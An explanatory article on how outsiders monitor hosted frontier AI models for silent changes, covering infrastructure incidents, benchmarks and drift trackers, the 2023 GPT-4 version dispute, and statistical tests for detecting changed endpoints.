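# Independent monitoring of frontier AI models over time

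## Hosted models and the people who test them from outside

Independent monitoring of frontier AI models is the repeated testing of the most capable commercial AI systems by people who do not work for the companies that sell them. It exists because most of these systems are hosted models, which run on a company's servers and which customers use over the internet. Customers never hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds to a text. The company can change a hosted model overnight without announcing it or changing the name or price, whereas a program on a customer's own computer stays the same until somebody updates it. Outsiders have to work out whether a model has changed using only what they send and what comes back.

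### The path of a request

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in her software, her request first goes to the harness, the software around the model that turns it into a product. The harness keeps the session history, attaches files, describes the tools the model may use, and sends all of this to the model. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, handled that history. The change was meant to delete older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

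The harness also puts a system prompt before the user's words. This is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. One test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

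Default settings, which apply when the user chooses nothing, can also change. Current models reason in text before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, because long reasoning had made the screen appear frozen, and reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. Most users had stayed on the default even though the product showed them how to change it. OpenAI also shortened three of ChatGPT's thinking times on January 10, 2026, two on purpose and the third, Extended, by accident. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the correction to February 4.

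After leaving the product, the request goes to the endpoint, the address for requests to a named model, where a router picks the servers that will handle it. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine load-balancing change. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong servers was likely to be sent there again.

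Servers that host the same model can use different chips. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for equal quality on all three. In December 2025 Parasail, a company that hosts models from other developers, switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that their monitoring system flagged a change in answers from a Parasail endpoint, and that Parasail then confirmed the switch.

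The inference software runs on the chips and carries out the model's calculations. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in February 2026 the company reworked this software, making GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. An entry for September 25 reports that a bug in image encoding had impaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had been released three days earlier. OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations, since results from launch week no longer reflected the service.

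Numerical precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, the computer uses to store each value in a calculation. Using fewer bits takes less computing but makes the results less exact. On Anthropic's Google chips, some steps ran at 16 bits and others at 32, and their results sometimes differed on which word was most probable, which caused the best candidate to be dropped. A company can also save computing resources by storing the weights with fewer bits, which engineers call quantization.

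The lowest layer of a hosted model is its weights, which the provider can replace while keeping the same model name. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI pointed the name chat-latest at a newer model for the fourth time since introducing the name in May, which switched every program using that name to the newer model.

Even when none of these layers changes, the same request can produce different answers. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the draw. At zero, the software is supposed to take the most probable token every time. Higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a 60% chance at temperature 1, that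 token has a 69% chance at temperature 0.5 and a 55% chance at temperature 2. Some variation can remain even at zero because, as Leshin and colleagues point out, the number of requests a server processes together can also affect the result. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature; GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom value.

### Snapshots, moving names and products

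Customers can protect themselves against part of this by requesting a snapshot, a model version that the provider says it will not change. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes the company's 2023 reasoning that a new model may improve on most measures but do worse at some tasks. Customers could therefore keep using gpt-4-0314, while the name gpt-4 pointed to the latest version.

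A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or a pointer that can move. Among Anthropic's older models, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer to the most recent snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation onwards, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that these newer undated names are pointers. The promise that a snapshot will stay fixed covers only its weights and configuration. The router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can all change, and Anthropic names an infrastructure update as the most likely explanation when a snapshot starts to behave differently. Companies also withdraw snapshots, after which nobody outside can test them. According to OpenAI's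 *Deprecations*, the company gave developers six months' notice in July 2026 that it would remove a group of older audio models and snapshots.

Outside testers find it even harder to track which model they are testing in consumer products such as ChatGPT. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) examined Claude through its web interface and could record only the visible model name and the time, because the interface shows no fixed version identifier. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and continued existing conversations on newer models. That month it also made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance, but did not list it in the model menu.

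Any company can host an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, so one model name may cover two dozen services. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a different unit of measurement, the "service object", defined by eight entries, S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t): the model variant, the provider, the protocol (the format of requests and replies), the usable length of input, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. The time of measurement matters most here, because it makes the same provider's endpoint in March and in June two objects, and treating them as one requires evidence.

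Many outside tests use the API, the interface through which programs reach a model, because it is easy to automate. The tester supplies the system prompt and settings, and the test bypasses the product's harness. All three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in layers that API tests bypass, and Anthropic found that the API was unaffected. A monitor that sent the same questions to the API every hour would have shown no change during weeks when users' complaints were correct.

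A fault in the underlying infrastructure can also affect the product. The 2025 routing error sent at least one message to the wrong servers for about 30% of people using Claude Code at the time. Whether a test detects such a fault can depend on where the tester buys access. According to Anthropic, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A test through either service would almost certainly have missed the problem affecting customers of Anthropic's own API.

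### Benchmarks, votes and trackers

Most outside monitoring relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and the pass rate is the share of tasks the model completes correctly. Detecting change over time requires a baseline, which is an earlier result to compare against, and enough runs to tell a real change from chance. When Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function, its code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a possible sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance explains the difference just as well.

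Some research groups and testing firms run each new model on the same tasks as its predecessors. In late 2026 these include the firm Artificial Analysis, the research group Epoch AI, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and a team at Princeton University. To compare models, they try to hold everything else constant. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a uniform setup for all models on a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks. On the Princeton leaderboard's page for one harness, *Claude Code*, Claude Sonnet 4 of May 2025 scores 46.67% on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025 scores 62.22% and Opus 4.5 scores 77.78%. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index. Using that index, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about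 seven weeks. Rankings this close can depend on a setting. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort but only tied with its rivals one effort level lower.

Preference leaderboards score models by people's votes instead of an answer key. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS set up. As Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* explains, a visitor asks any question, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The organisers use the votes to compute a rating for each model. This method suits requests that have no single right answer, and it measures which model's answers people like better.

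Degradation trackers began because developers kept reporting that a model had grown worse since its launch, and launch-day benchmark results could not show whether they were right. AI Stupid Level, a small company under the entrepreneur Ionut Adrian Visan, has tested models since August 8, 2025 and compares each one with its own past results. It pays for its runs from subscriptions and investment and takes no money from model providers. The company's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a schedule of programming tasks every four hours, longer reasoning and tool-use tasks once a day, and two short probes every hour to catch a sudden collapse. In September 2026 the company retracted 492 incidents it had reported, after it found a fault in its own measurement.

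Other trackers test the product itself. MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on part of SWE-Bench Pro. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the project grew out of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. *Did They Nerf Claude?*, a dashboard, asks Claude 50 expert-level science questions twice a day through Claude Code and an ordinary subscription. This is cheap, but its maintainer had to delete 21 results because the subscription hit its usage cap or the service partly failed. The questions do pass through the harness, but a test that asks short questions and then ends would have missed the March 2026 bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. To avoid this problem, Fred Benenson (2026), in *Introducing: Code Canary*, asks developers to rate their own working sessions. Stability Arena, the public site of Leshin and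 colleagues, checks only whether an endpoint's answers have changed, not how good they are.

### Two questions about time

Monitoring models "over time" can mean two things. Testers can check whether a named service has changed by keeping the tasks, settings and name fixed and varying only the date. They can also compare successive models, in which case only the model should differ. If a named service declines, customers no longer get what they tested and expected to keep getting. When testers compare successive models, a new model may do worse than an old one at some task even though neither has changed since its release.

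A single line on a chart can mix changes in an existing model with switches to a new one. ClawdBytes' *Arena AI model ELO history* (2026) describes a tool that draws one curve of Arena ratings for each company, following whichever of its eligible models has the highest rating at the time. A step in the curve may therefore mark a new model rather than a change in an existing one. MarginLab's tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the best current model, so its line also passes from one model to the next. AI Stupid Level restarts its calculation whenever it alters its tests, which keeps changes in the tests from being mistaken for changes in a model.

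Readers can still apply a clear result to a question the test did not address. On November 8, 2026, that site answered "Is ChatGPT getting worse?" by reporting that none of the nine GPT models it tracks had fallen below its recent baseline in the past 24 hours. The company runs its scheduled tests through the API, so the result does not show whether the ChatGPT application had changed. It also does not show whether ChatGPT's users would have preferred last year's model, because it covers only one day and compares each model with its own recent baseline.

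## A change in behaviour and a loss of ability

A model's test score can fall because its behaviour has changed, even if it has lost no ability. A model's capability is what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does by default with the prompt it gets. To earn a point on a benchmark, a model must be able to do the task, respond to the prompt by doing it, and give the answer in a form the scoring program accepts. Failing at any of these loses the same point, so the score does not show which one went wrong.

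In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor trace the distinction to how companies train chatbots. A company first pre-trains a model on a vast amount of text, which takes months and happens only once per model. Fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and can be repeated regularly, then shapes how the model responds to users. It can bring out a capability or suppress it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's capabilities to stay much the same across updates while its behaviour varied. Their reasoning applies only while the company keeps the same pre-trained model. A newly pre-trained model released under the old name could lack a capability its predecessor had.

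### The March and June versions of GPT-4

Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), the first well-known attempt to test users' claims that GPT-4 had got worse. At the time, OpenAI offered March and June 2023 snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through its API. Chen and colleagues gave all four the same tasks and compared the answers.

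The first version of the paper, from July 2023, covered 500 questions about whether a number was prime, 100 sensitive questions, 50 programming problems and 467 visual puzzles. GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of programming replies that worked fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5. Both models improved by about two percentage points on the puzzles.

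GPT-4 also gave direct answers to fewer of the sensitive questions, 5% in June against 21% in March. For these questions, the study included a test that separates capability from behaviour. The researchers put the same questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions, and the June version answered 31% of them. It could therefore answer at least 26 questions that it declined when asked plainly.

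The prime numbers got most of the attention. In a Fortune article whose headline had ChatGPT falling from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem", Confino (2023) wrote that the researchers had asked GPT-4 about one number, 17077, again and again. The percentages in fact cover 500 different primes. Headlines like this one invite the conclusion that GPT-4 had lost an ability, which follows only if three premises hold:

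1. The June version scored lower than the March version on the same questions, by more than chance explains.
2. The score depends on how well a model does the task, and not on a habitual guess or the layout of its reply.
3. The prompt suited both versions equally, so each one showed what it could do.

Chen and colleagues' figures clearly show that the score fell. The dispute was about what the score depended on and whether the prompt was fair.

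### Primes, code and the revised paper

Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering yes and zero by always answering no. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They left out any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed by a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March GPT-4 called almost all of the numbers prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task and that fine-tuning had changed which answer they guessed.

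Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August 2023. They added four tasks and 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. They also ran the mathematics questions with and without the instruction to think step by step, and scored the code again after removing everything that was not code. These choices changed the size of GPT-4's decline and in two cases turned it into an improvement.

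| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code, reply as received | 52% | 10% |
| Code, other text removed | 52% | 70% |

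The June version called nearly every number composite, which explains both its score of 51.1% and the original 2.4%. It got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes.

The March version could have scored 84% without real skill, by following a crude rule. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so calling those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Some of the March version's answers fit this explanation. It correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, which are divisible by 2 or 5, but accepted 4323 as prime after wrongly stating that division by 3 left a remainder. But Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers closely and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. The March version seems to have followed a valid procedure at least some of the time, with unreliable arithmetic, but we can't tell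 how often from the overall score.

The happy-number questions are better evidence that something useful had changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval, so a model could not do well by always saying yes or no. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its working at an average length of 2,163 characters and was usually right. In June, it did not follow the instruction to think step by step and replied in about 10 characters, usually that there was one happy number. When the researchers left that instruction out, the June version did slightly better than the March one. The June version had stopped responding to the instruction, but the study does not show that it could no longer do the working. To show that, the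 researchers would have had to try other ways of getting it to write out the steps.

For the programming test, Chen and colleagues asked for code only and sent each reply, unedited, to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which make a chat window display the code in a separate box but made the reply invalid as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had checked only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. The judge did also run LeetCode's tests, but they were right about the effect, because a correct program inside formatting marks still failed. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)* reports an outside rescoring in which the judge accepted 35 of the 50 June programs after repair, compared with 5 before. It had accepted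 26 from March. The revised paper gives the same results as percentages. With only 50 problems, chance may explain part of the rise from 26 to 35, but the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming no longer has any support.

Formatting can also produce a false gain. One added task used an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In March, the agent's software had rejected replies that were not in the required format, including at least one with the right answer.

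Chen and colleagues accepted that the June code was more often correct but still considered the formatting a problem, because they had asked for code alone. They proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and tested this. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalised the first letter. On three other simple formatting instructions, its results changed by four points or less. When the prompt combined two instructions, to remove quotation marks and to add a comma after each word, accuracy fell by 24%. That result is harder to attribute to a strict marking rule, though it is based on only one wording of the request.

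Zou, one of the study's authors, was more careful than the headlines. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different and offered side by side, so it did not show that OpenAI had changed a model in secret. A test for silent updates has to follow a single endpoint over time. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee, had said that the company did not change its API models without telling users, VentureBeat reported, and nothing in the study contradicts that. The difference between the versions still mattered to customers who used the name gpt-4, which could point to a new version over time, instead of a fixed snapshot. After feedback from customers, OpenAI extended support for some older models until at least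 June 2024, according to K-12 Dive.

### When a model needs a different prompt

A change in behaviour is hardest to tell from a loss of ability when a new model can do everything the old one did, but only if people ask differently. Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-language questions into database queries, built its product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had to switch when OpenAI retired that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's prompts passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1, for instance, failed to sort results by date when a user asked how something had changed "over time". The team then wrote longer prompts with strict formatting rules, worked examples and an instruction to infer what a question left unsaid, and GPT-4.1 passed every test. Because the team revised the prompts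 in response to the failures, the perfect score may not carry over to new questions, but it does show that GPT-4.1 could do the tasks it had failed.

For Tursio, this was a decline until it rewrote its prompts. Its software would have started making mistakes although nobody had touched the code, and the repair took work, including 110 new test questions that people had to check by hand. A company that wrote its first prompts for GPT-4.1 would have lost nothing. Ordinary users are in much the same position as Tursio, but they have no test suite for finding out which of their habits have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that knowing the capability still exists is little comfort to these users. A safety researcher who wants to know the most a model could do, by contrast, should count an ability in full even if the usual prompts no longer bring it out.

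Whether a model has declined therefore depends on how one defines the task, including the prompt and the required format. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 probably got better at writing correct solutions to easy programming problems, but it got much worse at answering one particular prompt with output that could be run unedited.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by settling on one style of prompt. OpenAI advised them to give GPT-4.1 more explicit instructions because it inferred less from hints than earlier models had, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that detailed instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise and make answers mechanical. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied prompts for detecting toxic comments and found that model updates could lower performance and affect the choice of prompt. A monitor that keeps its prompts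 fixed therefore measures what customers get if they keep their prompts unchanged, and may underrate a model that would do better with new prompts.

Formatting still affects comparisons between current models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. On a benchmark that tests whether models follow detailed instructions about their answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring. Under looser scoring, which ignores some surface formatting, the gap was 0.04 points. Xu and Wu treat the strict score as the main one because a reply that a program cannot read is as useless to it as a wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 4.1 points lower on hard mathematics problems, which formatting does not explain, since the scoring program almost always extracted an answer. But Xu and Wu gave every model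 the same prompt and medium effort setting, so GPT-5.6 Sol might still match GPT-5.5 under other conditions.

Researchers still describe such results as lost capability. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It defines a regression as a strict loss of prior capability, and counts cases that an older model judged correctly and its successor did not. For nearly all the model families, one of the two prompts produced far more of these cases than the other. Because the counts depend so heavily on the prompt, they measure behaviour rather than capability.

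Proving that a model has lost an ability is much harder than disproving it. A single prompt that reliably gets the right answers shows that the ability is still there, but even after many prompts fail, another might have worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to tell a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but does not use it. Outside testers can strengthen the evidence for a loss by trying many prompts, higher effort settings and lenient scoring, and by checking that the old version still succeeds under the same conditions. They cannot make that last check once the company has withdrawn the old version.

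## Whether an endpoint still serves the same model

To detect a silent update, outsiders need a definition of "the same model" that they can check without seeing the weights. Several recent studies use the definition from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). Given a prompt x, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Call this probability P(y | x) for the reference, which may be the same endpoint last month, and Q(y | x) for the endpoint under test. The two count as the same model if P = Q, meaning that every answer to every prompt has the same probability under both. Nobody can try every prompt, so a tester chooses some and checks equality on those. Two endpoints that agree when they continue Wikipedia articles may still differ on medical questions.

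A stricter definition would require the same configuration, meaning identical weights, software, filters and chips. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, care about configurations because a safety audit is of little use later if nobody can tell which system the auditors examined. OpenAI offered a partial check by returning a code with each answer, called system_fingerprint, which it said identified the configuration that produced the answer. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names. The four that were dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accompanied more than 19% of a snapshot's answers. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means and now marks it as deprecated.

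If each code stands for a configuration, a single snapshot amounted to dozens of different systems within two months. Under the looser definition P = Q, a company can rotate requests among many configurations and still serve the same model, as long as the mixture of answers that customers receive does not shift. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected no change in one of those snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between June and December 2025, though the two studies cover different months.

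### Why identical requests get different answers

A tester can't detect a model change just by sending the same request twice and comparing the replies, because the same model's replies often differ even at temperature zero. *The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sampled 1,000 completions from an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts.

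In a passage that the software blogger Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab says that nearly all endpoints are non-deterministic primarily because load varies, and with it the batch size, the number of customers' requests that a server processes together. A common explanation was that a chip runs many calculations at once and these finish in an unpredictable order. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* counters that a graphics chip repeating the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time.

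LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes how the software splits up long sums. This changes the order in which it adds the numbers, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

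Caching has a similar effect. When a request begins with text the server has recently processed, it can reuse the earlier calculations, which changes how many tokens it computes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the inference software changed, partly because of this kind of caching. Two successive requests may also run on different chips.

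Most of these rounding differences are tiny. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they have a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If one token changes, the rest of the answer can diverge, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. A test for change therefore has to collect many answers from each side of the comparison and check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from an unchanged endpoint would.

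### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues do this with ordinary text. In their main trial they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. They collected an average of ten continuations per passage from the reference and ten from the endpoint under test, each up to 50 tokens long. To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated the average similarity within the reference's answers, within the endpoint's answers, and between the two groups, and combined them:

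distance = (similarity within P) + (similarity within Q) − 2 × (similarity between P and Q)

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also agree at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The researchers rescale the similarities first, which does not affect the logic. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

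Chance alone will produce some distance, and one way to estimate how much is a permutation test. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original distance. If it is very small, the tester concludes that P and Q differ.

Counting matching positions is a rather crude way to compare texts, and it cannot distinguish every pair of distributions. In small samples, it works better than looking for identical answers, because long answers hardly ever repeat exactly. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against copies of five open-weight models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). Power was much lower for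 copies that stored numbers with 16 bits instead of 32. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, although the prompts were encyclopedia articles, which suggests that training a model for one purpose tends to change its answers on other subjects too.

### Comparing log probabilities

A text answer shows which token the draw happened to pick, and nothing about how close the others came. Some endpoints also report the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of a token's probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these numbers. After N requests at each of two dates, they average the log probability of each token i at the first date, a_i, and at the second, b_i. Their measure of change is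 the average absolute difference over all n tokens that appeared:

S = (|a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

If there were only two tokens, and their averages moved from −0.5 to −0.6 and from −1.2 to −1.0, S would be (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. They then use a permutation test to check whether S is larger than expected by chance.

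The single-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change to a model, even one meant to make the model more polite, because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights. This slightly shifts the output probabilities for nearly any prompt. Prompts of about 33 tokens were only slightly better at detecting changes than the single letter.

The researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark for change detectors, to measure how small a change the method could find. For each of five open-weight models, they made 58 altered copies by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They compared log probability tracking with Gao and colleagues' equality test and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for a changed model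 than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and equality testing 0.670.

The 95% confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the overall figures do not prove that log probabilities work better. The advantage is clearer for small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights gone, while the algebra questions needed about 6% and equality testing needed half. The task also contributed to equality testing's low score, since Gao and colleagues had tried the method on coarser changes.

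The algebra questions did so well partly because the researchers averaged how much accuracy on each question had changed, in either direction, rather than comparing total scores. If a model starts failing five questions and starts passing five others, its total score stays the same, but the average includes all ten changes.

### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Log probabilities are often unavailable. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 companies, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the first token of the model's output.

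A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives each token a score. If the scores of the top two differ by d, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(d/T) to 1. If a small update moves d from 0 to 0.01, the split at temperature 1 goes from 50:50 to 50.25:49.75, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At temperature 0.001, the same update makes the odds about 22,000 to 1, so an endpoint that used to return each token about half the time now almost always returns the same one. If one token had been well ahead from the start, the endpoint would still return it every time, and the tester would see no change. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small update grows without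 limit if there is a tie and shrinks to zero if there is not.

Border inputs are easy to find. Computers round the scores, which can produce exact ties that in theory should almost never happen, and noise from batching can tip a near-tie either way. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

The method has two stages. In the first, the tester sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these about 50 more times to record which tokens come up. In the second stage, the tester sends the same prompts a few more times, and repeats this for as long as the monitoring lasts. The simplest rule is to report a change if any token appears in one set of answers but not the other.

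This rule can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm because, by bad luck, one of the tied tokens did not come up. With k tokens tied, n₁ answers in the first stage and n₂ in the second, the chance of this is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 original answers and three later ones, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. With ten later answers, the second term falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The rule can also miss a real change. If one of the two tokens has stopped appearing, the rule misses this only if all 50 original answers were the surviving token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰, or effectively zero.

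So nearly all the risk is of false alarms, and using several prompts increases it. A tester who sends five such prompts three times each would get at least one false alarm in about 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the results across prompts. For each prompt, they calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. A prompt that used to split 50:50 between two tokens and now always gives one of them has a distance of 0.5. They report a change only if the average distance stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

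On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. The best other method that worked from text alone, a version of equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost. On models changed by a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT scored 0.87.

### Evidence that accumulates

A tester who checks an unchanged endpoint every hour and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time will get more than one false alarm a day on average. Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor, the system behind Stability Arena, to deal with this problem of repeated testing.

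Each of its measurements, which they call a fingerprint, takes 800 requests with short replies to a fixed set of prompts. Software turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. To compare the replies X from one fingerprint with the replies Y from another, the system calculates for each prompt an energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y)

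The method works like equality testing but uses distances instead of similarities. If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for random variation. The system adds up the results over all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

Stability Monitor then uses e-values to combine the p-values from successive fingerprints, all measured against the same baseline. If nothing has changed, an e-value behaves like the payout from a bet that is fair or worse than fair. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long they play. A monitor can therefore check its total after every fingerprint without multiplying the risk of a false alarm, provided that each new bet is no better than fair given the earlier ones. Once the total passes a threshold, Stability Monitor declares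 a change and takes the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

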